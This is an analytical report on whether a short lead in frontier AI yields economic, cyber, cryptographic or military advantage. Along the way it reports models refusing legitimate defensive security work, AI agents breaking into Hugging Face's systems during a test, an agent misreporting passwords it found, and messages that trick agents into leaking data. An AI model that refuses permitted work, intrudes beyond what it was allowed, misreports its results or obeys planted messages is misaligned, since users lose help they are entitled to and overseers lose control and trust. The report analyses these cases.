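Twelve games per model are too few to rank the models. A player with even odds in each game would win at least eight of twelve about one time in five. The effect of deadlines is less likely to be luck. GPT-5.2 lost six games, including all four open-ended ones. If deadlines made no difference, there would be only a 3 percent chance of its six losses including all four. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so something else about those scenarios may have caused the difference. Random accidents also affected the results.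 In the two games where GPT-5.2 annihilated Gemini, the simulation had turned a lesser nuclear move into all-out war.

Payne also compares the nuclear crisis games with an earlier tournament of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses whether to cooperate or to exploit the other. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this was ruinous, and Google's exploited cooperative opponents. Those models were a generation older than the ones in the crisis games, yet Payne saw much the same tendencies in both. A country's upgraded model may therefore keep a tendency that a rival has already learned to exploit.

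### Workers with better and worse models

The best evidence on how much a better model helps its users comes from an experiment with 300 professional translators. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) randomly assigned them to use one of 13 models or no model. They completed 1,800 short tasks, which were graded by experienced translators with no stake in any of the models. For each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the model, the translators took 12 percent less time, scored a quarter of a point higher on a seven-point scale and earned 16 percent more per minute.

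Merali also reports that a step between numbered GPT models, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4, cut the time by 23 percent and raised earnings per minute by 30 percent. Such steps took about 70 times as much computing power and are far larger than the one from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. Some of them took OpenAI years.

A weaker model still gave the translators most of the benefit. Merali estimates that a model trained with roughly a tenth of the best model's computing power would deliver 73 percent of the gain, and one trained with a hundredth would deliver 55 percent. The gains went mainly to slower translators, who saved 21 percent of their time with each tenfold increase in computing power, compared with 5 percent for faster ones. If this holds for other work, having the second-best model would hurt an agency with excellent staff less than one with mediocre staff.

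*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) describes a second experiment, in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers worked with one of 13 models or with none. Their tasks, such as evaluating a supplier's contract or revising a financial report, took about 26 minutes. Having a model raised basic earnings per minute by 81 percent. Each additional year of model progress cut the time taken by 8 percent. A tenfold increase in computing power seemed to cut it by about 6 percent, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

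If a year of model progress reduces task time by 8 percent, someone whose model is seven months behind takes about 5 percent longer to do the same task. In a contest that follows Tullock's formula, a side that is 5 percent stronger wins 51 percent of the time if m is 1 and 55 percent if m is 4. That would be a poor return on a lead that costs billions of dollars, but the experiment probably understates what current models can do. The participants typed into a chat window, and the models had few tools. On tasks that required several steps with other software, a year of progress saved only about 5 percent of the time, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Models have since become much better at such work.

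### Programmers and laboratory novices

Two other sets of trials compared people who had AI with people who did not. They provide less evidence about the gap between two models, but they are a good check on how much high test scores translate into better results at work.

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) found that experienced developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. In early 2025, economists and AI experts had expected AI to cut the time by almost 40 percent, and the developers believed afterwards that it had made them 20 percent faster. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalyses the data with a method for small samples, and the resulting margin of error just includes zero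 effect. The trial is therefore stronger evidence against a large speed-up than for a slowdown.

METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had taken part in the first trial were 18 percent faster with AI, and the new recruits were 4 percent faster, though both results are consistent with no speedup. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because 30 to 50 percent of developers chose not to submit some tasks that they did not want to do without AI.

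Going from 19 percent slower to 18 percent faster would mean that tasks took about 31 percent less time with the newer tools than with the older ones, which is several times Merali's yearly gain. Some of this improvement may come from practice or from the choice of tasks, and both estimates have wide margins of error, but the comparison suggests that progress in programming tools can make a large difference within a year. Workers' own impressions are less reliable. Workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers had been, gave lower estimates than any other group.

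Biology shows an even sharper contrast between test results and practical work. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory, 77 with the best models of the day and 76 with only the internet. Four people with AI completed the core series of tasks, compared with five without it. Forecasters had expected 27 percent of the AI group and 12 percent of the internet-only group to complete them.

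The group with AI did better on some measures. Sixty-nine percent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they generally got further through each procedure. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. So few people finished the core series that the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit on those tasks.

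The models often gave wrong details that a novice could not recognise, and 40 percent of the people with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. On computer-based biology questions and related tasks, by contrast, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026). Having AI made so little difference to who finished the laboratory work that a lead of a few months among mid-2025 models could hardly have mattered there. A later model that avoided giving wrong details might still change that result abruptly.

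### AI alone and AI with people

Merali's second experiment most directly tests whether a gap between models matters more when AI works alone. For the tasks that needed no other software, Merali also had experts grade answers that came straight from the models. These grades rose by half a point out of seven with each tenfold increase in computing power, and the best models scored above 6. People scored about 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whichever model they had. The people using AI improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse.

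This is odd, because a grade of 5 doubled a participant's pay, so anyone with one of the best models would have done better by submitting its answer unchanged. Perhaps participants couldn't tell how good the answers were, or asked worse questions than the researchers did. The translators' grades did rise with better models, possibly because professional translators can recognize a good translation. So people may limit the value of a better model mostly when they can't judge its work.

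The other experiments give this pattern only weak support. When nobody checked the weaker agent's mistakes, a stronger bargaining agent moved prices by about 1 to 14 percent on average, depending on the models and on which side had the better one. The stronger models' advantage was much larger in the simulated network attacks that UK AISI and CAISI ran. Only Merali's comparison isolates the effect of the human, because these tasks differ in many other ways, including the size of the gap between the models.

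If the pattern holds, how an organisation uses its model can matter more than a lead. Suppose a leader's model scores 6 by itself, but staff rework every answer and bring the grade down to 4.3. A follower with a tenth of the computing power would beat the leader by letting its model work alone, scoring about 5.5. Leaving out the staff may be a sensible risk for a report that somebody can correct next week, but it is a much worse risk for an order to open fire, where an occasional terrible mistake matters more than the average grade.

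### Opponents who adapt

The losers in these experiments had few ways to respond. In Project Deal, nobody could replace a Haiku agent, take over the bargaining or refuse to trade with Opus. A company that overpaid by 12 percent on every purchase could detect it by comparing its accounts with those of earlier years. It could then buy a better model, demand fixed prices or ask more sellers for quotes. Asking more sellers may work best. *MERIT Feedback* reports that buyers did worse against a monopoly with every model tested, so having other sellers to choose from helps even a weak bargainer.

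Adaptation could also help the stronger side. An agent that makes thousands of deals with the same weaker model could learn which arguments make that model give in and reuse them. Anthropic warns of cruder methods, such as messages that trick an agent into revealing information or taking actions its owner doesn't want. Experiments in which each negotiation starts afresh don't let the stronger agent learn such tactics, so they may understate its advantage.

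Opponents in Payne's games could learn about each other, and what they learned sometimes led to their defeat. But all the players were models, and none could leave the game. A government facing a better AI in a crisis could call an ally, replace its own model or stop taking the model's advice. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union bought cipher keys from John Walker, so it did not have to beat American computers at code-breaking.

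The workers in Merali's trials also had little time to adapt. They practised briefly with the model and spent about an hour or less on the tasks, while companies can spend years reorganising around a new tool. Short trials may therefore understate the value of AI to an organisation, but not necessarily the value of a lead, because a rival with last year's model can reorganise over the same period.

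## AI in cyber attack, defence and code-breaking

An attack on a computer either works or fails, so an AI can test its own work without waiting for a person to judge it. This may be one reason a lead of one generation has come closer to a usable advantage in hacking than in other fields. The best evidence comes from the months after April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better at hacking than earlier models.

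### A head start for defenders

Anthropic (2026) announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a model good enough to find them. The programme soon had about 50 partners. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, so the partners had a much better model to themselves for only about two weeks.

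Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The best indication of what one generation added comes from Mozilla, which found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. It had found less than a tenth as many in a slightly earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. In Merali's trials with office workers, by contrast, a year of AI progress reduced the time tasks took by only 8 percent. Anthropic chose the Firefox example, and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but several other partners also told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast.

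The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Anthropic accepts that many public models can find large numbers of flaws, but claims a clearer lead in finding the most sophisticated ones and in turning flaws into working attacks. UK AISI's tests support the claim about attacks, since Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated network attacks. If the gap is smaller for finding flaws than for exploiting them, that helps defenders who don't have the best model, because they can repair a flaw without building an attack.

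Repairing a flaw also stops any spy agency that had already found it from using it. A country can therefore use a better model to weaken its rivals' hackers without attacking anyone, although it may also lose some of its own ways into foreign networks.

### Why so few repairs

Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The number of flaws dropped steeply at each stage between discovery and repair:

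| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects | 530 |
| Known to be repaired | 75 |

(The 530 include some flaws that nobody had checked, because some projects asked to see everything at once.)

Anthropic normally gives a project 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and most of that time remained when the May figures came out. But serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

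Half a year later the backlog was much larger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings of all severities by 9 November, of which Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. Some findings were of little use. Anthropic had marked about 1,650 as duplicates, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

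Glasswing almost certainly repaired more flaws than the 217 counted. Mozilla alone had fixed more than that by May, and Anthropic says it can miss repairs that a project makes without announcing them. VulnCheck also found 442 published flaws it could attribute to Anthropic, and developers usually publish a flaw together with its repair. Even so, most of the findings were probably still unrepaired.

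Companies that own their code did better. Customers of an Anthropic security tool used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. Anthropic says the difference arises because a company can order its staff to repair its own products, while open-source projects mostly depend on volunteers. A group that handles security reports for many JavaScript projects closed from 17 September to 6 October to give its volunteers a rest. It still published 34 flaws that September, its highest monthly total (Gascón, 2026, *Newsletter #017*). Ten more volunteers would probably help such a group more than another generation of AI, unless the new model could write repairs that the maintainers trusted enough to accept without much checking.

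Anthropic seems to have drawn a similar conclusion. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it promised to shift its support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the fixes to users.

### How long the window stays open

UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. How much they can do in that time depends on how fast they work. Suppose a software team knows of 120 serious flaws and can repair ten a month, and attackers will have an equally good model in six months. The team will repair 60 flaws before then. An extra month of lead would let it repair ten more, while doubling its speed would let it repair all 120.

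A repair also protects only the users who install it. Publishing it can put everyone else at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (Zorz, 2026) reported that in October 2026 attackers were already exploiting a flaw called Node2Shell while users of Node.js, software that runs many websites, were still installing the update. Nobody has shown that AI played a part in those attacks, but a model that can turn a published repair into an attack within hours would make slow updating much more dangerous, even if the model couldn't find the flaw by itself.

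Recent open-weight models had matched closed ones after four to seven months. If that lag had applied to Mythos Preview, attackers would have gained an equally able model without safeguards between August and November 2026. But the jump in April was unusually large, so catching up may have taken longer. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that on 27 August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, said organisations had only months to prepare. Some of these companies sell security products and so gain from the alarm, but their estimate is close to what the institute's figures imply.

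AI models had advanced again by then. In September, OpenAI said its new Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and it at first limited the strongest of these abilities to trusted testers (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). Each new generation therefore gives those with early access another temporary advantage, often before defenders have fixed the vulnerabilities the last one found.

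### What attackers have done with weaker models

The best-documented case of a state using AI to hack came before Mythos. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, although the AI sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work. Because the group used an American model, China's lag in building its own did not limit the group while it had access. Anthropic closed the accounts once it noticed the activity.

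Attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, as far as VulnCheck knew. Defenders may have repaired the others in time, but attackers ignore most published flaws anyway, so the low count is weak evidence that the head start worked. Many attackers don't need new flaws. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) cites IBM's finding that human error causes most data breaches. If a spy agency used one of the new models to enter foreign networks in 2026, it had good reason to keep it secret.

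Weaker models are also cheaper. At the prices UK AISI used, one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek's model about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. If each run had a 2 percent chance of success, at least one of the 71 would succeed about three quarters of the time. This works only if the failures are independent and don't alert the defender, and repeated runs won't help if the model lacks a skill that the attack requires. These limits matter much less to a criminal who can rob any of a thousand small firms than to a spy who wants one particular ministry.

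### When the better model refuses

In July 2026 Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data, found that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Its security team wanted to use AI to help read the records of the intruder's actions. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it first tried leading models through their developers' commercial services. The services' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands.

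The team then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours work that would usually take days. Running the model in-house also kept the intruder's data and the stolen passwords inside the company. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reported that at least one of the models that had refused came from a leading American company, which Hugging Face did not name.

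The intruder was also American. OpenAI announced on 21 July that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken in during a test, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The defender therefore used GLM-5.2, a model months behind the frontier, to investigate an attack by frontier models. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the records, and a better model could have added little except speed.

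Refusals can cancel a large gap in ability. Suppose a strong model can do 90 percent of a defender's tasks but refuses half of them, while a weaker one can do 60 percent and refuses none. If the strong model refuses easy and hard tasks at the same rate, it completes 45 percent of the tasks and the weaker one completes 60 percent. The White House adviser David Sacks gave another example that month, saying that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refused to work on (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Sacks was arguing against restrictions on American models, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so both had reasons to publicise the refusals.

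Weaker safeguards would help criminals as well as investigators, so a better remedy is to check in advance who the user is. Anthropic already had a scheme that let approved security professionals work without some of the safeguards, and a company that had joined it before an attack might not have needed the Chinese model. A government can negotiate such access for its own agencies. Refusals therefore reduce the advantage of having a better model much less for a country's spies than for an ordinary company that discovers an intruder and needs urgent help.

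### The weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography protects bank logins, private messages and military orders with mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Much of it would fail against a large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built. Governments have therefore begun to replace it with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different problems. In 2026 AI began to find weaknesses in both kinds.

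In July researchers at Anthropic used Mythos Preview to attack HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says neither attack affected any system in use. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green said AI had become good at this work at an ideal time, because researchers could test the new post-quantum methods before the world came to depend on them. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice problems, which underlie the main post-quantum standards. The attack would require a quantum computer and does not break those standards.

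Two days later the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had told them of more serious discoveries, which affected cryptography already in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods at once. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to the lattice research (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

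On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the post-quantum standards. The companies did not disclose the names of the algorithms, their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Both will move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

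Outsiders had reacted very differently. In a post quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, called it "a big deal" and told people to replace anything that used RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older methods. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

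A new method can make a cipher much easier to break and still leave it secure in practice. Suppose the fastest computer would need 160 million years to break a cipher, and a new method makes the work a million times easier. Breaking it would still take 160 years. But a further thousandfold improvement would cut that to two months. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports something similar from unnamed sources. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

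### What a state could gain by keeping quiet

Suppose a government alone had such a finding and could turn it into a practical attack. It could read its rivals' new messages, and also any old ones it had recorded. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. A better cipher protects only the messages that people send after they adopt it, so a government could warn the whole world to switch and still read its archive, as long as it kept the method to itself. (This wouldn't apply to a weakness in digital signatures, which lets an attacker forge messages but not read them.)

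If the government kept the weakness secret, its own country would remain exposed, since American banks and companies use much the same cryptography as everyone else. An executive order from June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish the switch, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Without a warning, many organisations would probably take all the time they had. Whether secrecy is worth the risk depends on how soon a rival finds the same weakness.

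If a rival has a 1 percent chance of discovering a secret each month, the secret will probably last nearly six years. At 10 percent, the rival will probably find it within seven months. GCHQ kept its lead in public-key cryptography for two to six years, and IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret for about sixteen. The 2026 findings will probably not stay secret that long. Two companies with similarly capable models separately found weaknesses within months of each other, though they have not said whether they found the same ones. Chinese models trailed the public American ones by six to eight months in mid-2026. They may be further behind the unreleased models that made the discoveries, but their developers now know there is something to find, which gives them more reason to search.

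Theft could end the secrecy sooner. VandeHei reports that American intelligence officials feared that China would steal the research, and that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause it. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that slowing such research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. This argument suits both companies because they want to continue, but they made their discoveries separately, which is good evidence for it.

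The secret could be worth much more if an attack requires enormous computing power, because a rival might understand the mathematics and still lack the chips to use it. Whitehouse expected the threat to remain "the domain of national security", beyond the reach of criminals, which would fit an attack that needs that much computing power. If so, an American lead in hardware would be useful for longer than a lead in models.

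The American government compromised by warning the public but keeping the methods secret, which gave up some of the chance to read future messages. According to VandeHei, the companies had been discussing their progress with officials since the summer, and the secret held for months. The NSA then issued the warning sooner than the companies expected. The companies' own deadline is just under seven months after their statement. The Chinese lag is about as long, so the companies may finish shortly before a rival catches up.

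Other organisations will be slower. According to Whitehouse, about 70 percent of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption. Most of the public will get it through automatic updates, but Britain's deadline for its most important systems is the end of 2030. Foreign governments with old equipment may take longer, as they often did when Blaze studied the NSA's lead. If the weaknesses lead to a practical attack, American code-breakers could keep reading those governments' messages for years after telling them to switch.

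## AI in armed forces and intelligence services

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the best public test so far of whether better AI changes the result of a war. The United States had a leading language model in its targeting software, and Iran had built nothing comparable. American forces hit targets much faster than in earlier wars, but they had not won the war after nine months.

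### Targeting in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System is software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 by using AI to look for objects in drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the system puts data from satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals onto one map. Vision models mark possible targets in the images. A planner can choose a target, see which aircraft or missiles could reach it and order the strike from the same screen. Staff can also ask questions about all this material in plain English using a large language model, which from late 2024 was Anthropic's Claude.

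The Maven software helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war on Iran, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. The daily average is a better measure of the software's effect than the first day's total, because planners can spend weeks preparing the first day's targets.

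Much of the labour saving came before Claude. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An anonymous official at the agency that builds Maven's vision models told the journalist Katrina Manson that those models made targeting ten times as fast, and that language models made it another five times as fast. Even if the fivefold figure is right, it measures the gain from having a language model over having none, so it is weak evidence about the value of a newer one.

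Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, makes a larger claim in Stan (2026), *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. He says that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. At 40 hours a week, that is a fall from 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar's company sells the software, so he has an interest in promoting it. But if the claim is even roughly true, the labor needed for planning fell a thousandfold while the number of strikes in a day rose only tenfold, because crews still had to load the bombs and fly the aircraft. A better model that cut the four hours to two would add hardly any strikes.

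The extra strikes did not settle the war either. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and his son took over. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in late November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Bombing might have failed to achieve American aims whatever software was used to choose the targets. But the American lead over Iran in AI was much larger than one generation, so the war is strong evidence that a one-generation lead does not win wars by itself.

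AI may have reduced American losses. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who commands the Air Force's special operations, said that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" (Seck 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). Checking this would require comparing similar flights with and without the tool. Iran's side also had some access to American AI. In September, CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reported Anthropic's disclosure that an Iran-linked adversary had used Claude to try to target American naval forces.

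Speed did not guarantee accuracy. On the first day, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but the Pentagon has not published its inquiry. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, attributes the mistake to people failing to check old data. A better language model might have caught it, but only if somebody had given the model recent pictures and asked it to check the target.

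Evidence from earlier American operations is thinner. Shabibi (2026) found in *Maven's dawn* that civilian harm rose when American forces first used Maven's AI for strikes in Somalia, and found no evidence that the AI reduced it. The United States also loosened its rules for strikes there in 2017, so the AI may not have caused the rise. American forces reportedly used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in early 2026. Nobody has explained publicly what Claude contributed, so the raid's success can't be credited to it.

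Al-Monitor (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir had declined to comment on how well Maven had performed in Iran. Most of the published figures come from officials defending the war or from people selling a product. These figures give the number of strikes, which is easier to measure than their effects.

### Small models on Ukrainian drones

The AI on a Ukrainian attack drone does a much narrower job than Claude. The pilot picks a target on a video screen, and a vision model then follows it and steers the drone over the last few hundred metres, where jamming often cuts the radio link. The model has to run on a cheap, low-power chip, so it is thousands of times smaller than a leading language model.

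In March 2025 Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS, reported that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A unit then needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Developers and officers who provide such figures often want orders or funding, and results vary with weather, jamming and the target. Still, jamming stops so many piloted drones that a large improvement is plausible.

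Giving drones working guidance is worth much more than the next improvement to it. Suppose one army's drones hit 80 percent of the time and its rival's hit 75 percent. The rival can make up the difference by building about 7 percent more drones. Once the guidance works, the number of drones an army can build may matter more than the quality of its AI model.

The rival may also overcome jamming without AI. From 2024, Russian forces widely used drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and can't be jammed. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag, but it gave Russia much of the benefit of a better vision model.

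Both sides keep changing their camouflage, decoys and jamming, so a model that worked in spring may fail in summer. A team that retrains a modest model every week on new footage could therefore do better than one that updates an excellent model once a year. Carlos Perez, a security specialist, told The Cipher Brief, a national security website, that Ukraine had shown how to build AI into autonomous drones and that the United States was still learning. The United States had the best language models but was thus behind Ukraine, a much poorer country, in an important battlefield use of AI.

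### From public release to classified use

A new model is little help to an intelligence analyst who can't get the data into it. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that before such tools staff spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. An AI that did all the analysis instantly would have shortened the whole job by only 3 percent. Maven helped because engineers had connected the data sources, and only then did faster analysis make much difference. Central Command, the headquarters that runs American operations in the Middle East, had 179 of these sources in 2024.

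The model also has to run on classified networks, which are separate from the public internet. Anthropic became the first developer to put a frontier model on these networks about twenty months after it released Claude to the public in March 2023. OpenAI did not agree to supply models for these networks until early 2026, more than three years after it released ChatGPT in November 2022. Part of this delay was due to OpenAI's own rules, which banned military use until January 2024.

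Officials have to test and approve each model, which can take over a year, according to The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for commercial models to be in military systems within thirty days of their public release. That would be a big change for the department. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, says in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that even installing Microsoft Office there takes many months.

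An approved model may still be hard to use. One American official estimated that work that takes 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Pentagon's unclassified AI service did not let the official build agents or connect the model to email. This is one person's estimate, but a twelvefold difference in speed is far larger than the gain from a year of model progress in Merali's trials with office workers.

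People then have to learn when to trust the model. Each model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and Kahn worries that staff who know Claude's mistakes will keep checking for those after switching to a model that makes different ones. Few people have both the technical and the military skills needed. Captain Kyle Dotterrer, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes an army programme that trains officers in AI but leaves them with worse chances of promotion than other officers.

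Commanders also decide how much a model may do. Kahn described Claude's role in March 2026 as more like a chatbot's than an agent's. Claude summarised information and had no connection to weapons. That role limited both the harm from its mistakes and the value of a better model, because a person still had to read and act on every answer.

Finally, a unit may lose its network connection. The Cipher Brief reports that OpenAI's contract gives the Pentagon access to its models only through the cloud, so troops can't build them into equipment that has to work without a connection. In March 2026 the US Army announced ARIA, a project to develop AI for places where the enemy jams communications. Until such systems work, a ship with a modest open-weight model on its own computers may be better off than one that depends on a frontier model in a data centre.

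### The Pentagon stops using Claude

The United States lost the use of one of its own leading models over a contract dispute. Anthropic would not let the armed forces use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 an official complained that negotiating individual uses, or having Claude unexpectedly block some of them, was unworkable, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026).

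On 5 March, while American forces were using Claude in the war with Iran, the Pentagon formally named Anthropic a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's suppliers then had to remove Claude from their military work. President Trump had also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

The courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety, struck down one of two designations and blocked the wider federal ban. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The majority accepted the Pentagon's concern that a restricted model might shut down during an operation. Anthropic said it was considering an appeal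 to the full court.

By then the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude. Its chief AI officer had said on 17 March that starting the replacement would take more than a month, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, said that Maven had switched "months ago" and that about 90 percent of the whole move was done. The Pentagon missed its end-of-August target because so many systems contained Claude, and stopped using it around the beginning of October (정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, citing the BBC).

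Sankar says the change had no operational impact. Michael says that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Both men had reasons to make the change sound easy. Michael led the talks with Anthropic, and Sankar's company, Palantir, sells a platform on which customers can switch models. The heaviest recorded bombing came before the replacement could have begun, so the new models were not tested under the same conditions.

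Still, the Pentagon plausibly lost little, because it could turn to OpenAI, Google and xAI, whose models were also near the frontier. A country with only one leading developer would have had to accept that developer's terms or use a much weaker model. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, and that he would have thought so even without the dispute, because the leading company changes so often.

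### Does a lead of a few months matter to an army?

The Cipher Brief calls an American lead of a few months "effectively meaningless" in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. But slow absorption alone only delays the benefit of a lead. If two armies both need three years and one starts seven months earlier, it will also finish seven months earlier. It would lose that lead only if it took at least seven months longer than the other army to absorb AI.

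The time an army takes to replace a model matters more than the time it takes to install its first one, because it installs a first model only once. Suppose an American company releases a model in January, a Chinese company matches it in August, and China's armed forces need one month to put the Chinese model into use. They would then have it in September.

| Time the US armed forces need | Americans have the model | American lead in use |
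|---|---|---|
| 1 month | February | 7 months |
| 4 months | May | 4 months |
| 7 months | August | 1 month |
| 12 months | January | China leads by 4 months |

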